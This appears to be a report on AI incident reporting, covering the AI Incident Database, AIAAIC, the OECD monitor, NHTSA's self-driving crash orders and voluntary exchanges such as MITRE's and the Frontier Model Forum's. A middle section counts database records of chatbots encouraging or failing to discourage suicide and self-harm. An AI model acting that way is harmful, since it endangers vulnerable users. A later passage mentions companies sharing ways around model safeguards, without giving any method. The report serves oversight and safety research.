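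The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit founded to look after the database, now runs it. Since February 2024, the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes, has provided engineers and other help. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) wrote in January that the database had always had a tight budget and that its hosting costs had just jumped. In November 2025, users transferred enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times.

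McGregor hopes that companies selling governance, risk and compliance services will pay for the upkeep. The Collaborative announced a one-year trial with a few of them, led by Trustible. In return, sponsors get early access to data and direct input into the database's development. These companies benefit if their customers think AI is risky, so the arrangement could create a conflict of interest. There is no sign that sponsors have influenced which incidents the database includes.

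### From a news story to a record

Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia, agreed to let AI software transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The software falsely recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, published her story on August 14, 2026, and the story entered the AI Incident Database on September 18 as the basis of Incident 1695.

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a public report. An editor checks the article's title, author, date and text against the source, and decides whether it describes a specific event, whether the harm is more than ordinary friction, and whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The editors call this last check the "but-for test". Green's case passes easily, because without the software there would have been no false claim about drugs to upset her.

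Next, the editor looks for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new article to it as another report. Otherwise, the editor creates a new incident with its own number, title, short description, and labels for the developer, the deployer (the organisation using the system) and those harmed. If Green later sued, an article about the lawsuit should go into Incident 1695 rather than become a new incident. Editors make these matches by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a bottleneck and proposes software that ranks the most similar existing incidents for an editor to choose from.

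In the title of Green's record, the software "reportedly" added the claim. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses, so an editor does not have to establish what happened, which would be impossible in most cases. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database listed only two people who resolve submissions, McGregor and lead editor Daniel Atherton. Unlike an air accident investigator, neither can demand a recording or question a witness.

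The record is useful as a warning. A clinic that reads it might tell doctors to check AI transcripts before filing them. But to fix the fault, a developer would need the audio, the transcript and the model version, and a news story is unlikely to include them.

### Who finds the stories

In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that seven submitter names accounted for just over 70% of the 657 incidents in the database by May 2024.

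| Submitter | Affiliation | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | Lead editor of the database | 149 | 23% |
| "Anonymous" | Unknown | 96 | 15% |
| Khoa Lam | Former data editor | 93 | 14% |
| Ingrid Dickinson | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 49 | 7% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | University of Louisville | 29 | 4% |
| AIAAIC | Another incident collection | 25 | 4% |
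| Kate Perkins | Former data editor | 21 | 3% |

"Anonymous" may be many people, so the finding is about five individuals, one organisation and an unknown number of others. Current and former editors submitted 40% of all the incidents. Other people also take part. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) thank 96 named submitters in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, but most submitters send a single report.

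The database has since become much more dependent on one person. By July 2026 Atherton was credited with 902 incidents, "Anonymous" with 156 and Lam still with 93. The database then held about 1,600 incidents, so Atherton had submitted more than half of them. He submitted roughly 80% of those added since May 2024. If he left, the database might fall behind as quickly as the state officials' dam records have.

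These figures show who found the articles, which is different from who had first-hand knowledge of the incidents. Atherton learned of most incidents by reading about them, as anyone could. A hospital technician or an engineer with first-hand knowledge can get an incident into the database only by talking to a journalist or publishing an account that someone can link to. Anonymous submission doesn't remove this obstacle, because the database still relies on public sources. There is very little participation here in the sense used for pilots and railway workers.

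Journalists therefore matter more than submitters. In Agarwal and Nene's count, The Guardian supplied the most reports, 143, followed by The Verge with 95, The New York Times with 94, The Washington Post with 71 and Wired with 69. Vice, Reuters and the BBC each supplied just over 50. These eight outlets, all American or British, probably accounted for about a fifth of all reports at the time. The rest came from well over a thousand other websites.

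The latest incidents on the home page in September 2026 came from a wider range of sources, including local television stations in Florida and Kansas, a German-language Swiss newspaper and a California prosecutor's press release. This sample is too small to show that the overall balance of sources has changed.

A news story from Kansas described a police officer who had used a network of licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife. The story was almost four years old when it entered the database, within days of a similar case from California. An editor or submitter may have been looking for such cases, so the extra entries may not mean that police had begun to misuse the cameras more often.

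### AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

The AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") repository grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. Like the AI Incident Database, it takes submissions from anyone, and volunteer editors review them before publication. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found 905 incidents in it, about a third more than in the AI Incident Database. Its records include the country and sector of each incident. It does not publish contributors' names, and it reserved its data on harms for paying members.

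The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news articles and group those about the same event. It did not accept public submissions in 2024. Because software can read far more articles than a few editors can, the monitor's collection is larger than the two hand-edited ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three, screened the monitor's entries for actual harm involving AI, and merged duplicates. Of the 9,001 incidents since 2016 that remained, 6,129 came from the monitor and 2,872 from the hand-edited collections.

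| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds incidents | Submitters and editors | Submitters and volunteer editors | Software that reads the news |
| Public submissions | Yes | Yes | No, as of 2024 |
| What qualifies | Alleged harms and near misses | Incidents and controversies | Incidents and hazards |

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* points out that the different definitions make the totals hard to compare. The AIAAIC repository includes an entry about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene argue that the entry does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm or an infringement of rights. The AI Incident Database records potential harms separately as "issues", and its editors plan to align that category with the OECD's "hazards".

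The overlap between these collections can't be used to estimate how many incidents all of them miss, because that method requires independent lists and these all draw on news reports. Suppose 100 incidents occur and journalists cover 20 of them. If two databases each pick up 10 of those 20 at random, they will have 5 in common on average. The standard estimate multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap, which gives 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. This is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the 80 that journalists didn't cover.

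The OECD has also developed a common reporting framework, a format for describing AI incidents. If regulators in France and Japan both used it, for example, they could combine their records. McGregor says the framework builds on groundwork by the AI Incident Database and prompted the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to start work on incident standards.

A shared format does not oblige anyone to report, though, so it mainly helps organisations that have already decided to share. No public evidence shows that companies or governments regularly submit incidents through the framework. McGregor, who belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts, wrote in June 2026 that the exchange of data he had hoped for between companies, governments and independent groups had not happened.

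### What the news leaves out

The records overrepresent countries with many English-language journalists. In May 2024, 47% of the incidents in the AIAAIC repository were listed under the United States alone, 6.5% under Britain and 5.9% under China. India, with about four times as many people as the United States, had 2.3%. Some of the difference reflects where incidents happen, since many of the largest AI companies are American and their products also fail in the United States. But The Guardian is less likely to report a wrongful benefits decision in rural India than one in London.

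Coverage also varies by industry. Media, entertainment, sport and the arts made up 21% of AIAAIC incidents, and the car industry 9.5%. Tesla, Facebook and Google appeared most often as deployers in the AI Incident Database. Agarwal and Nene think the collections under-represent critical infrastructure such as telecoms and electricity. Failures there may be rarer, but a telephone company can also keep a faulty prediction model out of the news more easily than Tesla can hide a crash.

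News-based collections also cover slow or widely spread harm poorly. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these collections contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few chronic ones. If a hiring tool rejects slightly too many older applicants, or a medical device overstates patients' risk of disease, journalists have no story until someone compares many cases.

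#### Missing causes

News stories usually report what a system did and who was harmed, but rarely why the system failed. In one of the oldest records, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The two news stories that Russo and colleagues quote agree on the basic events, but the quoted excerpts do not explain why the machine hit the can, which operators of other warehouses would need to know.

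Paeth and colleagues divide such gaps into two kinds. Some facts exist but outsiders can't get them, such as the design of a model. Others no longer exist, for instance because nobody kept logs or someone destroyed them. Compulsory reporting would help with the first kind, but not with lost logs. Proving that the AI caused the harm is also a problem, because an editor has to judge what would have happened without it, and even the company may not know.

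The database's managers have tried to work around the gaps with a classification scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which records the likely technical cause of an incident and marks it as "known" or "potential". This is a sensible way to use expert guesses without presenting them as facts. By 2024, however, annotators had applied the scheme to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. The scheme is also a poor fit for deepfake scams, because the software often works as intended and the person using it causes the harm.

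Outsiders can learn much more when they have better evidence. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites a 2022 study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. The study could identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, because public bodies had investigated the crash and published their findings. Most incidents in the database have no such investigation.

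#### One event or many

Editors must also decide what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database has a single record for the scandal, although each family's case could have counted as a separate incident. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to affect decisions, and the harm continued long afterwards because authorities took many of the children into care.

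Some Tesla crashes have their own records, while another record covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes. A reader who adds up the records could count some crashes twice and count a dozen others as one. McGregor and two colleagues proposed a category of "variants" for repeated failures with the same system, the same cause and similar harm. The category could save editors work, but someone would still have to find out whether two crashes had the same cause.

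Mengesha and colleagues show how badly this can distort a count. They searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those records rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. A few of the 2025 records describe many people at once, and one draws on user numbers released by OpenAI, without which most of the apparent rise would disappear.

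They propose estimating harm and use separately. If harmful conversations doubled while the total number of conversations tripled, the risk per conversation fell by a third. They treat the number in the incident database as a minimum and look for better sources, such as surveys or companies' own figures. Where the plausible range is too wide, they recommend giving no answer.

They also prefer trends to totals, because a constant bias does not affect a trend. This is generally reasonable, but the AI Incident Database's biases have changed. Atherton's share of all submissions more than doubled in about two years, so a change in what he looks for could easily be mistaken for a change in AI.

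#### Disputed records

Putting several articles in one record helps when people disagree about an event. An early record on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, contained 18 reports because observers disagreed about how far technology or human error was to blame. The number of reports also roughly indicates public interest in an event, but not its severity.

Responsibility is harder to label correctly. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a case in which hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems. The database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, whereas the researchers counted only organisations that provided or ran the system. The database also has a public page of reports flagged for possible errors. This is better than hiding them, but readers who download the data still have to check it themselves.

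### How often companies respond

The managers hoped that companies would fill some of these gaps. In December 2022 they introduced "incident responses", public statements in which a developer or deployer at least acknowledges what happened. A good response would also explain the cause and how the company will prevent a repeat. Companies often publish similar accounts of cyberattacks.

Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in a March 2025 copy of the database. Only 48 incidents (5%) had a response, and the share was 5.8% among incidents added since the scheme began. These figures are probably somewhat low because an editor has to notice and label a company's statement. Even so, the scheme has clearly not produced a steady supply of technical explanations.

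Richards and colleagues did not find that companies responded more often when it was clear who had built and run the system. Large technology companies that were both developer and deployer often gave no formal response. The greatest demand for action, including new laws, followed deepfakes whose makers were unknown. They also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI receive fuller responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

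Richards and colleagues conclude that the database is not very good at its original purpose of teaching engineers to avoid each other's mistakes. They think it is more useful as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react to harm. News stories suit this use because journalists report public reactions in much more detail than software faults. But the researchers can still compare reactions only to incidents that somebody considered newsworthy, and they acknowledge that the patterns may not hold for other incidents.

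### AI incidents in company filings

Companies might still disclose incidents outside incident databases. Those listed on American stock exchanges must file reports telling investors about important risks and events. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether known AI incidents appear in these filings.

The researchers started with the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of these to 21 listed American companies. For each match, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

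| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general warnings were often vague, and only 84 of the 278 mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm. Companies that disclosed something specific had usually suffered a large loss or faced formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise, its self-driving car business.

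The searches seem to have been thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents that had no specific disclosure, and found no specific disclosures that they had missed. One of the seven specific cases, about General Motors' collection of driving data, was hard to classify. They later decided that the filing did identify the incident, which would raise the number of identified incidents from four to five.

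The companies did not necessarily break the law in the other 300 cases, because they only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A false answer from a chatbot makes little difference to the value of Alphabet. Four companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, accounted for more than three-quarters of the matched incidents. The researchers did not search press releases or company blogs, where companies may have discussed incidents openly. They also had to leave out 243 incidents because the companies involved were private, so the study provides no evidence of how those companies behave.

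Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger sample. They matched 1,901 incidents from the three collections to the filings of listed companies, including some foreign ones. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. The two studies share many incidents, so they are not fully independent, but they used different methods.

In the larger study, Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether each company had disclosed the general type of risk, even if it never mentioned the incident. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of incidents involving errors, breakdowns or attacks on a system. The rate was lowest, at 2%, for harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A company can lose money when its car crashes or its chatbot gives bad advice, but seldom when its search engine takes readers away from independent newspapers. Rules written to protect investors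 will therefore not produce a full record of harm to other people.

### Why companies and governments have not joined

McGregor always intended the database to be one of many, with companies and governments keeping their own collections and sharing them, which is why he chose the name "Collaborative". In June 2026 he gave his view of why this had not happened.

McGregor mainly blames liability for companies' reluctance to report. A person who sues over a faulty product must show that it caused harm, and a company's candid record of harms from its AI could help them do so. McGregor thinks this risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

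He adds that many companies collect similar information under other names, such as user complaints, bug reports and model flaws. This suggests they find the information useful but don't want to label it as harm or publish it.

Liability probably explains much of why companies don't report incidents, but McGregor doesn't test this directly. It should be less of a deterrent for near misses, because an event that harmed nobody gives nobody grounds to sue. Yet companies have not reported many near misses either. They may hold back because a near-miss report can later prove that they knew about a danger, or because they gain nothing by contributing to a database they can already read for free. A company that reports would get neither the immunity nor the confidentiality that pilots get, and the database has a public page listing each company's incidents.

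McGregor's explanation for governments is political. Officials have long collected reports of security flaws in software, and companies generally accept this because it helps them defend against attackers. A government list of harms would instead help people sue powerful companies, so those companies have reason to resist it. He points to the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose power to publish reports of dangerous products remains contested.

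The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for a U.S. government database of AI incidents, and several other research groups have backed the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). In June 2026 a member of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, which would create a path to federal reporting. McGregor expects a difficult argument over the bill's definitions and thresholds.

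He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they have experience and face less opposition, and to label the data clearly as such. They could add other kinds of incident later, but they may never do so. A database of attacks on AI systems would omit Green's false medical record and the Dutch benefits scandal, because neither involved an attack.

His advice to companies is even more cautious. He says they should collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without creating new liability. Doing this well might make a company's products safer, but other companies would learn nothing from it, so it would do little to create the shared memory that McGregor set out to build.

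### What independent collections are good for

Despite these limits, independent collections can record incidents even when those involved decline to take part, which the systems for pilots, railway workers and hospitals cannot do. Most large freight railways stayed out of C3RS, but Tesla and Meta are among the companies with the most entries in the AI Incident Database. The collections also include private companies, which investor filings mostly miss, and harms such as fraud and discrimination that no single safety regulator covers.

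Incident collections built from news reports are cheap enough for a small non-profit to run, and many people use them. McGregor counted more than 400,000 active users of the AI Incident Database in 2025. That number does not show that anyone prevented an accident, but there is some evidence that the database is useful in teaching. Richards and colleagues cite a study in which a university lecturer used it in a machine-learning course, and students finished with a better understanding of AI harms and a greater sense of urgency about them.

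A public record also lets outsiders check other sources. Chincholikar and Chawla could measure how little information companies gave investors only because someone else had already listed the incidents. The same records could help test new reporting laws. If a well-documented incident meets the legal threshold but never appears in a regulator's files, the regulator can ask the company why.

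## Self-driving cars: crash reports ordered by the US regulator

American carmakers already have to report some failures of their AI. Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has ordered more than a hundred companies to report crashes of cars that can steer themselves. Unlike C3RS, which most freight railways did not join, this reporting is mandatory, and NHTSA publishes much of what it receives. NHTSA says on its website that it previously had few timely sources of information about these crashes, and that notices varied between manufacturers.

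### Who must report, and when

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on a power the agency already had under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act to "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports", according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). An order is quicker than a regulation because the agency does not have to publish a draft and consider comments first, but it binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) counts 108 on the first list, including software, robotics and ride-hailing companies as well as carmakers. In May 2026 there were 106. Drivers never have to report under the order, and a start-up that tests driverless cars has to do so only once NHTSA adds it to the list.

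A company must report a crash only if it happened on a public road in the United States and the automation was on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. A crash counts even if the automated car itself hits nothing, such as when it brakes suddenly and another car runs off the road into a fence.

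The deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash, even if it has not yet confirmed the facts. Notice can come from the car's data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, gives the maximum fine for breaking this part of the law as $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

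### Driver assistance and full automation

The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance (Level 2) steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and the supervised version of its Full Self-Driving software. Full automation (Levels 3 to 5), which includes driverless taxis, does all the driving, at least in the conditions it was designed for.

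| Worst result of the crash | Driver assistance | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage only | No report | Monthly report, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something |
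| A near miss | No report | No report |

If a driverless taxi hits a parked van and does $8,000 of damage, its operator must report the crash, even if nobody is hurt and no air bag inflates. Tesla need not report the same crash by one of its cars on Autopilot. NHTSA justifies the difference by saying that a fully automated car drives without a human's involvement.

### What the amendments changed

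The 2021 order gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update ten days after notice, according to a summary by the law firm Buchalter, *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). A 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as engaged (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023).

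NHTSA loosened its crash reporting rules in April 2025. The change was part of a package that also expanded exemptions from vehicle safety standards, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline and stopped requiring reports of many minor bumps in which another driver hit a stationary automated car. Companies also no longer had to send updates when they had learned nothing new.

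Companies also no longer had to file a monthly report when they had no crashes. This saved paperwork, but it removed a statement that NHTSA could later check. A company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to look for them.

NHTSA's right to demand the reports also depends on approval from the White House's budget office, which last gave three-year approval in March 2023, so NHTSA applied again in 2026. It received 14 comments, four of them from one person, and most supported an extension. Some, including Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit consumer group, raised concerns about the definitions and the published data. NHTSA kept the 2025 version of the order unchanged, but it plans to turn the order into a regulation, which a later administration would find harder to drop.

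### How many reports, and from whom

NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year, 3,704 of them on driver assistance and 5,425 on full automation. It says the estimate for driver assistance matches the number companies have been sending under the 2025 rules. Full automation accounts for nearly 60% of the expected reports even though far fewer cars have it. Almost half of the full automation reports are monthly reports of minor crashes, which makers of driver assistance don't have to file.

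Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes by August 2025, including 40 of the 43 fatal crashes on file, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa*. That averages fewer than 600 a year. If NHTSA now receives about 3,700 driver-assistance reports a year, either Tesla's reports have risen steeply or other manufacturers now send most of them.

### Why better detection makes a company look worse

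A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Some cars transmit data to the manufacturer automatically after a crash. The maker of a car that does not may hear nothing until the owner complains or sues, and even then may not know whether the driver had the system switched on. Suppose two companies sell driver assistance:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 100 million | 100 million |
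| Reportable crashes that happened | 100 | 200 |
| Share the company learns of | 90% | 20% |
| Crashes reported | 90 | 40 |

Company A's system crashes half as often as Company B's, but A reports more than twice as many crashes. If B put transmitters in all its cars and learned of 90% of its crashes, its count would rise from 40 to 180 even though its cars crashed no more often. A company that worries about bad publicity therefore has a reason not to improve its detection.

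Critics of the data often ask for mileage, which many companies don't publish. Mileage would help if one company's cars drove much farther than another's, but A and B drove the same distance, so B would still appear safer, with 0.4 reported crashes per million miles against A's 0.9. To compare them fairly, a researcher would also need to know each company's coverage. NHTSA has declined to require mileage in the reports, saying that it collects them to find defects and not to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can ask for mileage when it investigates.

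Counts of fatal crashes should be less distorted, since police and journalists rarely miss a death. But the manufacturer still has to find out whether the system was on, and a violent crash can destroy the equipment needed to determine this. A letter from Senator Markey's office says that this has reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes, and that Tesla's data may therefore undercount some of the most serious incidents. Tesla's 40 fatal crashes could reflect heavy use of its systems, good data or a real danger, and the counts alone do not show how much each contributed.

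### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise promptly reported the crash to NHTSA but did not mention the dragging.

The taxi's cameras had recorded the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage Cruise first showed its officials ended when the taxi stopped, before the dragging. The department heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the video and, on October 24, suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Lawyers it hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to do so in meetings with regulators, but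 that a poor internet connection had interrupted the playback and nobody had described the dragging.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Teslarati reports that the agency cited a series of incomplete incident reports. Two months later Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in return for deferred prosecution. NHTSA's fine was about 1% of the maximum the agency later quoted to Tesla. Losing its permits to run driverless taxis in California probably hurt Cruise much more.

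The report on this crash omitted the most important fact about how the taxi behaved, but a study of coverage would count the crash as a success because the report reached the database on time. NHTSA has nevertheless rejected proposals for independent checks on every report, arguing that they would add work and delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh. It prefers to compare reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and to investigate when something looks wrong.

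### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*). Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. NHTSA (2025) says that Tesla sent many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

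NHTSA's letter of September 25 listed more than 120 reports, equal to about 5% of all the crashes Tesla had reported by then. For some, Tesla gave the source of its knowledge as "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that the crash data was in its systems before anyone noticed it. If so, it is debatable when the company had "notice". NHTSA asked for the date of notice in each case and a list of every system failure since August 2021 that might have affected reporting.

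The agency also said it had received allegations that Tesla knew of other crashes through customers' claims and had not reported them. In September it told Tesla to list every such crash. On October 10, NHTSA dropped that demand in a revised letter and asked Tesla to explain how it handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data does not confirm. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash, described in The Independent, that killed four people. Tesla blamed a drunk driver for that crash, but under the order a company's duty to report depends on whether the automation was allegedly on, not on who was at fault.

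The questions in the September letter covered faulty communication equipment but excluded equipment damaged by the crash itself, so the inquiry left out the crashes that the senator's letter is about.

Tesla sent a first set of answers on November 21, 2025. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asks NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", because competitors could otherwise learn how its cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a fine since then, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla's explanation was true or whether any crashes are still missing.

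### The industry's objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main trade group for carmakers, says that the order takes far more work than NHTSA estimates. NHTSA allows two hours for each report, half of it an engineer's time, and estimates 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry, down from 31,319 under the previous rules. The Alliance replies that companies must also examine crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Under a separate early-warning rule, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022.

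The objection is reasonable, but the amount of work is small. If each of those 18,000 cases took half an hour to check, that would add 9,000 hours, raising NHTSA's estimate by nearly half. The total would still equal only about 14 full-time jobs across an industry that sells some 16 million vehicles a year in the United States. The actual workload is probably larger, since companies have to follow up ambiguous claims for months, but it would have to be many times larger to seriously burden a large carmaker, though it might be harder for a start-up to handle.

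The Alliance also wants NHTSA to stop collecting reports on driver assistance. It argues that the driver remains in control, that about half of new vehicles now offer the technology, and that NHTSA can learn of defects from owners' complaints and the early-warning reports. NHTSA answers that the reports have informed many investigations.

The Alliance also objects to the 30-second window, preferring the five seconds used in a European rule. If a driver takes the wheel ten seconds before a crash, American rules require a report, but a five-second limit would exclude the crash. NHTSA kept the longer window because drivers can be confused during a handover, and because a change would make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

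Companies persuaded NHTSA to require fewer duplicate reports. Until 2025, the operator of a driverless taxi and the maker of its software might both have had to report the same crash. NHTSA now requires a second report only from a company that has different information. This reduces double counting but removes a useful check, because one company's report can reveal what another left out.

NHTSA limits what companies can withhold from the public as trade secrets. Since 2021 companies have been able to claim confidentiality for three parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA publishes the rest every month, except for personal details, and says that police reports already contain similar facts. It receives the confidential parts but cannot legally share them, even with state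 governments.

### What the reports exposed and what they miss

Mandatory reporting has given NHTSA evidence that it could use against an unwilling company. In October 2024, reports that Tesla had to file under the order helped prompt NHTSA to investigate crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, such as fog or glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a suspected defect in which the system does not detect that visibility is too poor for it and does not warn the driver. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars until March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded it and extended it to about 3.2 million. NHTSA got these reports without promising Tesla the kind of immunity offered to pilots.

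Other companies learn less from the reports than NHTSA does. Tesla has often withheld its written accounts from the public, so an engineer elsewhere might learn that a car hit a cyclist at a junction but not what the software did in the seconds before. The pilots' accounts in NASA's public database are more useful here.

The order also leaves out near misses. Some commenters wanted companies to report them, along with crashes that the automation prevented, but NHTSA refused because of the extra work. Medical device makers, by contrast, must report some near misses. If a driverless car runs a red light but hits nothing, its operator does not have to report it, even if the operator has a complete recording.

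The order does not cover harm that involves no crash. It defines a crash as a physical impact, so if a taxi blocks an ambulance and nobody and nothing gets hit, the company need not report it, even if a patient dies because of the delay. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA probably learned of the pattern mostly from other sources, such as complaints and news stories.

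## Voluntary exchange of incident reports among AI companies and with governments

NHTSA learned of many Tesla crashes because it could order Tesla to report them. No federal regulator has similar authority over the companies that build chatbots and AI agents. Since 2024, companies and federal agencies have set up or proposed several ways to share incidents voluntarily.

NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, in which companies, researchers and governments continuously trade lessons, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government authority about a particular event. SAFE, the exchange proposed by a group of technology companies, mixes the two because its members would join voluntarily but then have reporting deadlines.

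| Exchange | Who can take part | Who receives the information | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Any organisation can submit | MITRE, then trusted contributors | Launched October 2024 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The Forum's member companies | Other members | Signed by March 2025 |
| Federal AI information sharing and analysis centre | Probably operators of critical infrastructure | A centre led by the Department of Homeland Security | Planned since July 2025 |
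| SAFE | AI developers and users, cloud and tool providers, researchers, infrastructure operators | The exchange and its members | Draft, August 2026 |
| Federal key practices | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Published October 2026 |
| H.R. 9333 | Not yet settled | The federal government | Introduced June 2026 |

### MITRE, the Frontier Model Forum and the planned federal centre

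MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, launched its incident-sharing initiative with more than a dozen partners, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Organisations use a website to report attacks on their AI systems or failures of those systems. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the reports with a group of trusted contributors. An organisation that submits an incident is considered for membership of that group, so contributing can earn it access to the shared reports, an incentive that a free public database lacks.

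MITRE protects contributors through confidentiality but cannot give them immunity from lawsuits. The public can read MITRE's separate case studies of attacks on AI, but not the reports in its exchange. MITRE does not appear to publish a count of submissions, so outsiders cannot tell whether access to others' reports has persuaded many companies to send their own.

The Frontier Model Forum is a smaller, more exclusive group, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and later joined by Amazon and Meta. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had agreed to tell each other about ways around a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These companies have similar products and face similar attackers, so a warning from one is likely to be useful to the others. The group is also small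 enough that members can notice who never contributes.

Much of the information covered by the agreement concerns hazards rather than incidents. A company can share a way to bypass its safeguards without saying whether anyone has used it. That makes sharing easier, but even if companies exchange many reports, few could describe actual failures. The Forum publishes general guidance but does not appear to publish the number of reports exchanged.

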